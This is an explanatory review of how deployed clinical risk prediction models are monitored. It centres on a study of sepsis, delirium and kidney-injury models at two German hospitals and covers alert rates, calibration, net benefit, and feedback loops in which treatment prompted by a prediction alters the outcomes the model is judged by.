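The main risk of choosing patient groups in advance is overlooking the one with the problem. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, note that separate checks of sex and age can miss a problem that affects a combination of the two, such as one in girls under 18. Their method tests whether the gap between predictions and outcomes varies with each characteristic, splits the patients on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of variation, and repeats the process within each part. They warn that the resulting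 groups can be small and their estimated errors unstable. The estimates can be tested on independent data, and they recommend checking how the pattern changes when the smallest groups are left out or the risk model is specified differently.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding groups in which a model's performance has declined. An expert first sets a minimum group size and a tolerated loss of performance. The method then uses one part of the data to find a group and the rest to test whether the group's loss exceeds that limit. When the researchers moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to one that serves many disadvantaged patients, its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average. In one group that the method found, which made up 41.8% of patients at the second hospital, accuracy fell by 15.4%.

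The method also flagged the number of emergency visits as a likely cause, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this feature differently. After they corrected the mismatch, the change in patients no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any group the method found. The same problem could arise within one hospital if it replaced its data feed.

Discovering groups this way takes a lot of data, partly because the records used to find a group cannot also be used to test it. In a simulation with 8,000 records from each of two settings, the method of Singh and colleagues detected a real change in the relationship between features and outcome only 56% of the time. A group smaller than the minimum size will also never trigger a warning, however badly the model performs for its members.

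A check that finds no difference between groups is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how small a difference it could have detected. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested an auditing method on synthetic patients with known differences in error rates between groups. The size of a difference was only loosely related to how often it reached significance, with a rank correlation of 0.56. Dividing each difference by the smallest one the available cases could detect raised the correlation to 0.78. A hospital that reports no difference for a group should also report the smallest difference it could have detected.

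## Alert rates and clinical decisions: the study at two German hospitals

Nurses and doctors see a model's alerts, not its AUROC or calibration curve, and alerts can become much more frequent even when those two measures barely change. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues measured all three on the same patients and estimated whether the alerts did more good than harm. At one of the two hospitals they studied, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose by almost half in three years, although sepsis was no more common and the AUROC changed little.

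### Six models

Hospital M, the Medius Klinik in Nürtingen, is a community hospital. Hospital H, in Bad Oeynhausen, specializes in heart disease and diabetes and does a lot of heart surgery and intensive care. The records cover 189,775 stays at M and 180,976 at H, from 2009 to 2021. For each hospital, the researchers trained separate models to predict sepsis, acute kidney injury and delirium, a sudden confusion that often follows major surgery.

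All six models are transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. Their inputs included laboratory results, vital signs, medication, past diagnoses, and conditions that software found in doctors' and nurses' notes. Clinicians working with the team listed features that would reveal the outcome being predicted, such as those that usually appear only after a doctor suspects the condition, and the team removed them.

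| | Hospital M | Hospital H |
|---|---|---|
| Training years | 2009–2017 | 2017–2018 |
| Test years | 2018–2021 | 2019–2021 |
| Sepsis threshold | 2.67% | 2.93% |
| Delirium threshold | 2.40% | 2.79% |
| Kidney injury threshold | 19.97% | 23.13% |

The researchers took the sepsis and delirium labels from diagnosis codes at discharge. For kidney injury, they used the KDIGO criteria, an international definition based on laboratory values.

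For training, the team kept five patients without the condition for each patient with it. One in six patients in the training data therefore had the condition, whereas fewer than four in 100 of the hospitals' actual patients had sepsis or delirium. This made the raw predictions too high. The team corrected them with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the outcomes with the model's raw output as its only input. They fitted it on about 10% of the training set, held back for this purpose. Recalibration of this kind does not change AUROC.

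They used the same held-back patients to choose each decision threshold, picking the one that brought two error rates as close together as possible:

Overdiagnosis rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Underdiagnosis rate = FN / (FN + TP)

FP is the number of false alerts, and TN is the number of patients who correctly triggered none. FN is the number of missed cases, and TP is the number of cases that triggered an alert. The two rates are the ordinary false-positive and false-negative rates under other names. "Overdiagnosis" is slightly misleading because doctors usually use it for finding a real disease that would never have harmed the patient. Here it means only that a patient without the recorded condition triggered an alert, which a nurse may have dismissed in seconds.

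### Stable ranking, uncertain calibration

The table compares the first and last test years for each model.

| Hospital | Condition | AUROC | Patients with the condition | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | Kidney injury | 0.905 → 0.907 | 14.6% → 17.6% | 22.4% → 26.6% |
| M | Delirium | 0.976 → 0.962 | 2.2% → 2.6% | 10.8% → 15.4% |
| M | Sepsis | 0.963 → 0.956 | 1.7% → 1.7% | 11.9% → 17.2% |
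| H | Kidney injury | 0.908 → 0.914 | 25.2% → 25.6% | 32.7% → 32.8% |
| H | Delirium | 0.947 → 0.936 | 3.3% → 2.9% | 20.6% → 20.5% |
| H | Sepsis | 0.974 → 0.984 | 3.7% → 3.9% | 12.8% → 12.8% |

AUROC did not differ significantly between any two years for any model. It fell most for delirium at hospital M, where the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about 2.5% to 3.8%. Delirium was also the only condition for which AUROC fell at both hospitals, so "stable" may slightly overstate the performance of those two models.

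The tests could have missed sizable declines. The published test result for kidney injury at hospital M (Z = −1.171) implies roughly 10,000 hospital stays per test year, which would include about 170 sepsis cases in each of 2018 and 2021. With so few cases, a drop in AUROC would have had to be almost 0.03 to be significant, four times the drop observed.

The evidence on calibration is mixed. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues plotted a calibration curve for each year and calculated the expected and maximum calibration errors, which are the average and largest gaps between predicted and observed rates. Neither error rose clearly over time for any model. But at hospital M, the sepsis and delirium curves moved away from the diagonal at higher predicted risks, which the researchers described as a calibration shift. At hospital H, they found a slight shift for sepsis and none for delirium, although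 the paper's abstract suggests a shift for both conditions at both hospitals. They found no shift for kidney injury at either hospital.

At least two explanations could reconcile the curves with the error scores. Errors confined to the few patients with a high predicted risk may barely affect either score. Or the curves may have been off by a similar amount every year, which would mean the models were miscalibrated but did not drift.

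Kidney injury is far more common than the other two conditions, which might be the only reason its curves looked steadier. The researchers tested this in two experiments. First they randomly discarded kidney-injury patients to see whether a smaller sample would produce a shift. Then they removed enough cases from the test and calibration data to make kidney injury as rare as delirium. No shift appeared either time. The second experiment also makes Platt scaling an unlikely cause of the shifts in the other two conditions, because the kidney-injury predictions then needed about as large a correction as the delirium ones.

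The remaining explanation, which the researchers favor, is that discharge codes change with coding policy while laboratory criteria do not. This is plausible because Hospital H recorded delirium in only 1.15% of its patients overall but in about 3% during the test years, after it had worked hard to recognize the condition better. Labeling kidney injury by discharge codes as well, and checking whether its calibration then shifts, would test the explanation directly, but no one seems to have tried this.

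### More alerts for the same number of cases

Cabanillas Silva and colleagues report the alert rate for every year but do not say how many alerts there were for each true case. Dividing the alert rate by the share of patients with sepsis gives the lowest possible figure, the one that would apply if the model had missed nobody:

| Hospital and year | Patients with sepsis | Patients with an alert | Fewest alerts per true case |
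|---|---|---|---|
| M, 2018 | 1.67% | 11.86% | 7.1 |
| M, 2019 | 1.49% | 13.12% | 8.8 |
| M, 2020 | 1.24% | 14.65% | 11.8 |
| M, 2021 | 1.66% | 17.17% | 10.3 |
| H, 2019 | 3.70% | 12.82% | 3.5 |
| H, 2020 | 3.86% | 12.47% | 3.2 |
| H, 2021 | 3.89% | 12.79% | 3.3 |

The cleanest comparison is between 2018 and 2021 at hospital M, because sepsis was equally common in both years. At best, one alert in seven was correct in 2018 and one in ten in 2021. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the second version of Epic's sepsis model was correct for 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged, but at thresholds that caught only 60% of cases.

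The same subtraction shows that, if the model caught every case, 10.2 of every 100 patients triggered a false alert in 2018 and 15.5 did in 2021, a rise of 5.3. Fewer than two patients in 100 had sepsis, so even if the model had caught no cases in 2018 and all of them in 2021, false alerts would still have risen by more than 3.6 per 100 patients. This estimate is consistent with the study's charts, in which the overdiagnosis rate for sepsis at hospital M rose by about five percentage points while the underdiagnosis rate stayed level.

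Chance is very unlikely to explain the rise in the alert rate. With about 10,000 stays a year, the rise is more than ten times its standard error, while the fall in AUROC is about half of its standard error. The alert rate is far more precise because every patient counts toward it, whereas the AUROC is based on very few cases.

The other two models at hospital M also produced more alerts, but for partly different reasons. The researchers write that alerts increased while incidence remained similar. This is true of sepsis but less true of kidney injury, which became more common. The lowest possible number of alerts per case stayed at 1.5 for kidney injury but rose from 4.9 to 5.8 for delirium.

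A model can trigger many more false alerts without a visible change in calibration because the sepsis threshold is so low that a very small shift in predicted risk is enough. Suppose the additional 5.3% of patients had moved from a predicted risk of 2% to one of 3%. All of them would now trigger alerts, but the expected calibration error could change by no more than about 0.0005, which is too small to see on a calibration curve drawn from 0 to 100%. These patients would also still rank below most of those with sepsis, so AUROC would hardly change.

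Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suggest that alerts increased because patients' records contained more observations each year, partly due to longer stays. The study counts an alert at any time between admission and discharge, so a longer stay gives a patient more chances to cross the threshold. If each day carried an independent 2% chance of a false alert, about 10% of patients who stayed five days would trigger one, compared with about 15% of those who stayed eight days. AUROC would not reflect these extra chances, because the researchers calculated it from predictions at the end of the stay.

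Longer records can't fully explain the rise in alerts at hospital M, because records also grew longer at hospital H, where alert rates held steady. Hospital H's shorter test period doesn't explain the difference either, since hospital M's sepsis alerts rose by four percentage points between 2019 and 2021 alone. The age of the training data might matter. Hospital H's models were trained on the two years just before the test, while hospital M's were trained on nine years of records, most of them from before 2016, when medication data first became available. The researchers did not test whether the older training data made hospital M's models more sensitive to longer records.

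Later work also links worsening performance to how hospitals collect data. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in clinical use at one large healthcare organization. Worsening performance was more strongly associated with changes in the availability and timing of data than with changes in the patients.

### The surge of spring 2020

Cabanillas Silva and colleagues compare their results with the much faster rise in alerts that Wong and colleagues found at 24 US hospitals when COVID-19 arrived. Wong's team aligned each hospital's data by the week of its first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

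| | Three weeks before first case | Three weeks after first case |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Two weeks later there were 1,504 alerts a day, and the share had reached 23%. Larger hospitals generally had an increase, while results at smaller ones varied.

The number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Cancelling elective surgery can explain a higher share of patients with an alert, but not a higher number of alerts. The patients who remained or newly arrived must have triggered more alerts, as one would expect if many were severely ill with COVID-19. Wong and colleagues point out that even correct alerts might have had limited use, because hospitals had designed their responses to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections.

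The German researchers report no such surge. The increase at hospital M began before the pandemic, and the sepsis model at hospital H missed fewer cases during it. However, a short surge is hard to detect in yearly figures. If hospital M's alert rate had doubled for six weeks in 2020 and been normal for the rest of the year, the yearly rate would have risen by about 1.5 percentage points, and it did rise by 1.5 points from 2019 to 2020. The steady climb before and after makes a gradual cause more likely, but only monthly figures could show whether there was a surge.

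### Weighing true alerts against false ones

More false alerts are clearly worse than fewer, but a hospital also needs to know whether a model is still worth using. Net benefit is a measure designed for that question. For N patients and a decision threshold t, it is

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

The weight depends on how many false positives a doctor would accept for each true positive, which the threshold implies. At a 10% threshold, like the one for the ovarian tumor model ADNEX, a doctor accepts up to nine false positives for each true positive, so each false positive has a weight of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) illustrate the unit of net benefit with prostate cancer biopsies in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. A net benefit of 0.07 is worth as much as finding seven dangerous cancers per 100 men with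 no unnecessary biopsies.

Doctors and patients differ in their priorities, so analysts usually calculate net benefit over a range of thresholds. They plot it against the threshold to make a decision curve, and also plot the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. A model is worth using at a given threshold if its net benefit is higher than both.

A decision curve can settle questions that AUROC and calibration leave open. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, describe two models for deciding which men with a raised PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, need a biopsy. One had a higher AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. The decision curve showed that the choice between them was unimportant. Neither was better than biopsying every man unless the risk threshold for biopsy was above 30%, and few men would accept a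 threshold that high.

At hospital M's sepsis threshold of 2.67%, the weight is 0.0267/0.9733, or about 1/36, so one correct alert offsets about 36 false ones. The figures below again assume that the model missed no cases.

| Per 100 patients at hospital M | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 1.67 | 1.66 |
| False alerts | 10.19 | 15.51 |
| Deduction for false alerts | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Net benefit | 1.39 | 1.23 |

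The 5.3 additional false alerts per 100 patients reduce net benefit by only 0.15, as much as missing three cases of sepsis in 2,000 patients would. This loss still matters, because it is about a tenth of the model's net benefit. But the model remains far better than alerting nobody, which has a net benefit of 0, or alerting everyone, which would have one of about −1.

Cabanillas Silva and colleagues compared the decision curves of every pair of years for each model and found no significant difference at the thresholds they considered relevant. They concluded that the calibration shifts had not affected clinical utility. This is unsurprising with thresholds this low, because the calibration curves at hospital M left the diagonal at higher predicted risks. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% triggers an alert whether the true risk is 20% or 40%. As Van Calster and colleagues (2024) note,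 net benefit does not depend on how accurate a prediction is as long as it is on the correct side of the threshold. The result is good news for anyone who uses the model only for alerts, but a doctor who reads the percentage itself might still be misled.

Before comparing the years, the researchers also made sepsis equally common in all of them by adding cases to the years that had fewer. The highest possible net benefit equals the event rate, so without this adjustment the model would look worse in a year with little sepsis. The adjustment is sensible for judging the model, but it hides a change that the hospital would have experienced. In 2020, only 1.24% of hospital M's patients had sepsis. On the same assumption of no missed cases, the net benefit that year was about 0.87 per 100 patients, more than a third lower than in 2018. Adjusting the sepsis rate to its 2018 level would raise the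 2020 figure to 1.30.

The significance tests are a weaker point. Vickers and colleagues (2023) argue that such tests are of little use for net benefit, because decision-makers should choose the option with the highest expected benefit even if its advantage is not significant. They also show that significance can be hard to reach at low thresholds. For a hypothetical prostate cancer model with good discrimination and almost perfect calibration, showing a significant advantage over a biopsy for everyone would take about 12,000 men at a 7.5% threshold, and even 250,000 would probably be too few at 5%. These sample sizes do not apply directly to a comparison between years, but false alerts have even less weight at a threshold of 2.67%.

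Comparing the net benefit in 2018 with that in 2021 is also somewhat odd, because a hospital cannot choose between the two years. In 2021 it can keep the model as it is, raise the threshold, update the model or switch it off, and it needs to know the net benefit of each option for its current patients.

### What the weight leaves out

All of this depends on the weight of 1/36, which no doctor at either hospital chose. It follows from the threshold, which the researchers set to balance two error rates. Van Calster and colleagues (2024) advise against choosing thresholds by statistical criteria of this kind, because the threshold should come from the medical consequences of each error. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues do defend low thresholds in general on clinical grounds, arguing that most clinicians would consider sepsis, delirium or kidney injury much worse than the nuisance of an alert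 and some extra monitoring. That is surely right about a single alert, but it doesn't establish whether a missed case should count as 36 times as bad as an unnecessary alert or, say, nine times.

With a weight of one ninth for each false alert, the same alerts at hospital M would have had a net benefit of 0.54 per 100 patients in 2018 and −0.06 in 2021. The model would have gone from useful to very slightly harmful, with no significant change in AUROC. A hospital that weighted false alerts this way would want a threshold of 10%, which would trigger far fewer alerts than the study's threshold of 2.67%. Whether the study's alerts were still worthwhile in 2021 depends on whether staff would accept more than about nine false alerts for each true one.

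Net benefit also weights every false alert equally, however many came before it. But when staff receive too many alerts, they may start to ignore them, including the correct ones. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two ways this alert fatigue might happen. Staff may be overloaded by the work of telling informative alerts from uninformative ones, or they may become desensitized by seeing the same alert repeatedly. Either way, a false alert for one patient makes a correct alert for another less effective, which net benefit does not account for.

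If the additional false alerts at hospital M led staff to ignore just one correct alert in eleven, the lost benefit would equal the entire deduction for those false alerts. It is unknown whether the false alerts would have this effect, because the study used old records and no staff were responding to the alerts.

Fatigue probably depends on more than the number of alerts. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* also mentioned bad timing, time pressure and alerts that had little to do with their role. Some felt less fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A survey that measured only fatigue from a sepsis alert could therefore miss the worst case, in which nobody reads the alert.

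When staff time is limited, false alerts can also reduce a model's benefit by more than the formula implies. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the benefit a hospital can achieve with its actual resources the realized net benefit. In one of their examples, a model recommends patients for intensive care but only three beds are free. Suppose that hospital M's nurses had time to follow up ten sepsis alerts per 100 patients and took them in random order. They would have reached 84% of the alerts in 2018 but only 58% in 2021, and the realized net benefit would have fallen from 1.17 to 0.72. That is a loss of almost 40%, compared with about 10% if they could follow up every alert. Taking the highest-risk patients first would reduce the loss, perhaps by a lot.

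Another option is to start from the workload. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of palliative care models, set the threshold to produce alerts for a desired share of patients and valued the outcomes separately. A hospital using this approach would notice an increase in alerts immediately, because it would have to keep raising the threshold to hold the workload constant.

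### Two versions of the conclusion

The researchers submitted the study in August 2023, and the journal accepted it in October 2024. In the abstract of their 2023 preprint, *Evaluating the longitudinal model shift of Machine Learning-based clinical risk prediction models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues wrote that AUROC looked stable but that "the presence of model drift becomes evident" with other measures. They cited calibration curves and the alert and overdiagnosis rates, but did not mention decision curves.

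The published paper is more cautious about drift. It says that further analysis "suggested" a calibration shift for some conditions, and its discussion opens by stating that there was no significant model shift in the period. It also adds the decision curves and concludes from them that the changes had no impact on clinical utility. Here the published version is the bolder of the two, because its evidence is a set of non-significant tests at thresholds where false alerts carry little weight.

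Hospital M's alert rates certainly changed. The calibration shift is less certain, because the researchers judged it by eye and the error scores did not confirm it. The sepsis model probably remained worth using if staff really would accept dozens of false alerts for each true one and kept responding to all of them.

### Limits of the evidence

The high AUROCs come from predictions made at the end of a patient's stay, when the record is most complete and an alert is least useful. The same team had earlier tested versions of these models in live use at both hospitals and a third in Stuttgart. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals* (Sun, Depraetere and colleagues, 2022) reports an average AUROC of 0.942 on the day of discharge but only 0.831 at the end of the day of admission. For delirium at Nürtingen, the live AUROC at admission was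 0.809, compared with 0.853 on past data. Admission-day AUROCs matter more for early treatment, but nobody has reported how they changed from year to year.

Counting one result per patient can also make a model look better than it seems to the people who use it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the second version of Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.86 when researchers used each patient's highest relevant score, but 0.62 when they assessed individual predictions over time. There were six false alerts for each true one by the first method and 24 by the second. Hospital M's alert rates are per patient, so they do not show how often the same patient triggered an alert.

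Discharge codes are a problem here too because they give no time of onset, so an alert that came after the diagnosis counts as a success. The number of true alerts in the net benefit calculation is therefore an upper limit on the number of useful ones. But if coders missed some cases of sepsis, a few of the "false" alerts were correct.

The choice of training years probably made the models look more stable than they would have been in practice. The team discarded hospital H's records from before 2017 because the early labels were unreliable, and the preprint reports significant data shifts when earlier years were included. Excluding unreliable labels is reasonable when building a model, but a hospital that had installed a delirium model in 2014 would have used it while recorded delirium became more common. The study does not show how such a model would have performed.

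Most of the authors worked for Dedalus HealthCare, the company that developed the models, but they declared no conflicts of interest. The data and code are private for commercial and legal reasons, so outsiders cannot redo the analysis. However, the authors published the rising alert rates, which do not make their product look good, and the yearly figures are detailed enough for readers to draw their own conclusions.

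The 2021 results are also harder to interpret because the software was already showing alerts to staff at both hospitals during the live test, which Sun and colleagues place in the first half of that year. Some patients in the 2021 test data may therefore have received earlier treatment because of an alert from a similar model. If that treatment prevented sepsis, a successful warning would appear in the records as a false alarm.

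## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome it is judged by

In the 2021 data from the German hospitals, alerts may have prevented the events they predicted. The same problem can affect any model that prompts treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen with a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. The model gives a patient a high risk, doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. The record then shows a high prediction and no event, just as it would if the model had been wrong, so the model appears less accurate when treatment works better.

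### A correct prediction that looks wrong

Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them would have the event without treatment. The decision threshold is 20%, so all 100 trigger an alert and receive a treatment that halves their risk. Fifteen have the event. The O:E ratio is 15/30, or 0.5, which would normally mean that the model predicts twice the true risk, but its predictions matched the patients' risk without treatment.

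The ranking also seems to get worse, even though 15 people have avoided the event. If the hospital has 900 other patients with a correct predicted risk of 5%, AUROC is 0.66 without the alerts and 0.58 with them, because fewer of the patients who have the event now come from the high-risk group.

As Van Calster and colleagues (2023) point out, nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention. The hospital therefore can't tell from these outcomes alone whether the model overestimates risk or the alerts are working. An analyst who assumes the former will recalibrate the model, which lowers the predictions for such patients to 15%. The next 100 similar patients then fall below the threshold and go untreated, and 30 of them have the event. If the hospital recalibrates every year on the latest outcomes, the cycle repeats:

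| Year | Predicted risk | Treatment | Events per 100 patients | O:E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 15 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 15% | No | 30 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 15 | 0.5 |

The hospital would have done better to leave the model alone, with 15 events every year instead of an average of 22.5.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that repeated refitting can lead to a lasting oscillation like this one, or to a stable score that predicts patients' risk after the score itself has influenced their treatment. Their proof assumes that treatment increases smoothly with the score, whereas treatment in the example depends on a threshold.

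A score that settles can also be harmful. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) consider a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat in proportion to predicted risk, the score might settle at 30%, because a patient with that score gets a milder treatment that leaves their risk at 30%. The prediction is correct, but the patient's risk is three times what it would be with full treatment.

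Refitting the whole model can also distort the weights of individual features. Liley and colleagues give the example of a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. If doctors see the high scores and take patients off the drug, a model refitted to the original prescriptions and the later outcomes will underestimate the drug's risk.

### A harmful prediction that looks right

The opposite happens when a poor prognosis leads doctors to withhold treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their hypothetical case, a hospital does not offer ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies. Once the records contain enough deaths like this, retraining lowers the predicted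 survival of such patients to 0%. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital cannot learn this from its own records because it no longer offers them ECMO.

Measured performance can even improve as patients are harmed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer center that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients. The center builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth and treats only patients with slow-growing tumors, who tend to live longer. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit more from it.

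With invented numbers, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing | 40 | 20 |
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing | 60 | 60 |
| AUROC for survival | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and AUROC rises because the deaths are more concentrated in the group with the worse prognosis. Calibration would reveal the change at first, because the model still predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors. But if an analyst recalibrates that prediction to 20%, both measures will look good while the harm continues.

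Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUROC means benefit or harm in a simplified setting where the model divides patients into two groups, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Earlier practice | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
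| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

They also proved that a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where treatment has no effect. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This follows under their assumptions, but in a real hospital an unrelated rise in risk could cancel out the effect of successful alerts and leave calibration unchanged.

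### Performative prediction

Both kinds of feedback are examples of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it is meant to predict. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the concept to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. If θ stands for a model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that arises once that model is in use. Ordinary training minimizes error on a fixed distribution, whereas performative risk is the average error on the distribution that the model itself brings about:

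PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is a patient's features and outcome, and ℓ is a penalty for prediction error, such as the squared error that the Brier score averages.

A model is performatively stable if refitting it to the data that result from its use gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has lower performative risk. The score that settled at 30% is stable, which shows that stability does not guarantee good care.

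Optimality does not guarantee it either, because performative risk measures only how accurate the predictions are. In the radiotherapy example, correct predictions would have a Brier score of 0.24 when everyone is treated and 0.20 when only patients with slow-growing tumors are treated. The second policy has the lower performative risk because it makes deaths easier to predict.

### Changes the model did not cause

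Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call a shift endogenous if decisions based on the model cause it and exogenous if it comes from elsewhere. An aging population is an exogenous shift. An endogenous shift occurs when a readmission model prompts follow-up care that keeps patients out of the hospital, which changes the link between their features and readmission.

An observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio of 0.5 could come from successful alerts or from a better drug that every patient now receives. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment doesn't show which is responsible, because other policies may have changed at the same time. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. The alerts are unlikely to explain a large fall in events if clinicians rarely follow them. If clinicians usually do, the alerts may have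 caused the fall, though it could still have another cause.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that monitoring requires a causal target when acting on a model's predictions changes the outcomes it is judged by. The choice of target affects whether a hospital can use its existing records or needs data from an intervention, such as randomizing alerts.

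### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

One remedy is prediction under intervention, which estimates a patient's risk under a specified treatment. The model estimates E[Y(a)|X], where Y(a) is the outcome the patient would have under treatment a. For the 100 patients in the first example, it would predict a risk of 30% without treatment and 15% with it. The 15 events among treated patients would match the 15% prediction, so an analyst would have no reason to correct the model.

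Adding treatment to an ordinary model as another feature does not achieve this. Doctors tend to treat patients who are already at higher risk, so the treatment can appear harmful. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* that models of cardiovascular disease often estimate the effect of blood-pressure drugs in the wrong direction. An alternative is to fix the drug's effect at a value from randomized trials. This assumes that the effect applies to the model's patients and that no unmeasured factor distorts the estimate.

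Repeat visits can also lead a model to count part of a drug's benefit twice. Suppose a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 140 starts taking a drug and returns with a reading of 130. The double counting occurs if the model includes both the drug's full effect and the new reading. Sperrin and colleagues avoid this by continuing to use the reading of 140, which assumes that the patient's blood pressure would have stayed the same without treatment.

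They tested several such models on records from four million people in the UK. A version that could handle many interventions had an average calibration error of 0.005. Adding a conventional model for each patient's starting risk reduced the error to 0.001. Both errors are small, but good calibration on observed outcomes can't directly confirm what would have happened under another treatment. The more flexible versions also require researchers to know how each intervention affects the outcome, such as whether a drug works only by lowering blood pressure.

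### Learning from untreated patients

A hospital could instead monitor the model only on patients who received standard care, since the model did not alter their outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues show in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) that this can work for calibration under either of two assumptions.

The first is conditional exchangeability. Among patients with the same predicted risk and the same values of any other factors in the analysis, whether doctors treat a patient must be unrelated to how that patient would fare without treatment. This fails if doctors choose whom to treat using signs of illness that aren't in the record. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 30% would have that risk if nobody treated them, but doctors treat the ones who look sickest. The event rate among the untreated patients might be only 20%.

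The second assumption, time-constant selection bias, allows for such a gap as long as it does not change. If the gap stays at 10 percentage points, a rise in the event rate among untreated patients from 20% to 25% means that the underlying risk of the whole group has risen from 30% to 35%. But if doctors came to trust the model and stopped relying on their own impressions, the untreated patients would resemble the whole group, and their event rate would rise to 30% although nobody's underlying risk had changed.

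Such changes in trust are plausible. Feng and colleagues cite research on TREWS, a sepsis warning system, which found that how likely clinicians were to respond to alerts depended on their earlier experience with it. If doctors trust a model so much that they treat nearly every high-risk patient, few untreated patients remain and a decline in the model's performance takes longer to detect.

AUROC is less suitable for this kind of monitoring because untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks. Weighting each patient by the inverse of their probability of going untreated could correct for this in principle, but the hospital would have to estimate those probabilities while doctors' behavior was changing.

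### Testing whether outcomes respond

Randomization avoids assumptions about why doctors treat some patients and not others. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions of 0 or 1 at random and testing whether outcomes differ between the two groups. If α₀ and α₁ are the event rates in the groups, their estimate of the number of patients needed in each is

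N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

The constant corresponds to a 5% significance level. A hospital would presumably randomize whether staff see an alert instead of making up predictions. With event rates of 30% without an alert and 15% with one, the formula gives about 60 patients per group.

Sixty patients per group is probably too few, because the expected difference would only just reach significance, so the test would miss it about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 120 patients per group. The ethical objection is that withholding alerts from 120 such patients would lead to about 18 additional events.

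Smaller effects require far more patients. If alerts reduced the event rate only from 30% to 27%, the formula would require about 1,740 patients per group. The test could also miss an effect if alerts helped some patients and harmed others equally. Gower-Winter and Krempl have not tried the test on hospital alerts. Their case study with real randomized data used clicks on an online fashion store, where the effect was so weak that the test detected it only about half the time with samples of 100,000.

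Randomizing whole hospitals or teams would show whether access to a model improves patients' outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider such a cluster-randomized trial the best way to show that deployment is safe. However, Balcarcel and colleagues note that a trial can take years, and the model may be out of date by then.

### Withholding scores to keep a model accurate

A hospital that needs to update a model regularly could also withhold the model's scores for a randomly chosen group of patients, called a holdout set, and retrain only on that group. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply this idea to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the holdout set would receive ordinary care without a score, so their outcomes would show the risk under that care. Women who had a score but went untreated would not be an adequate substitute,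 since the score may have influenced the decision not to treat them.

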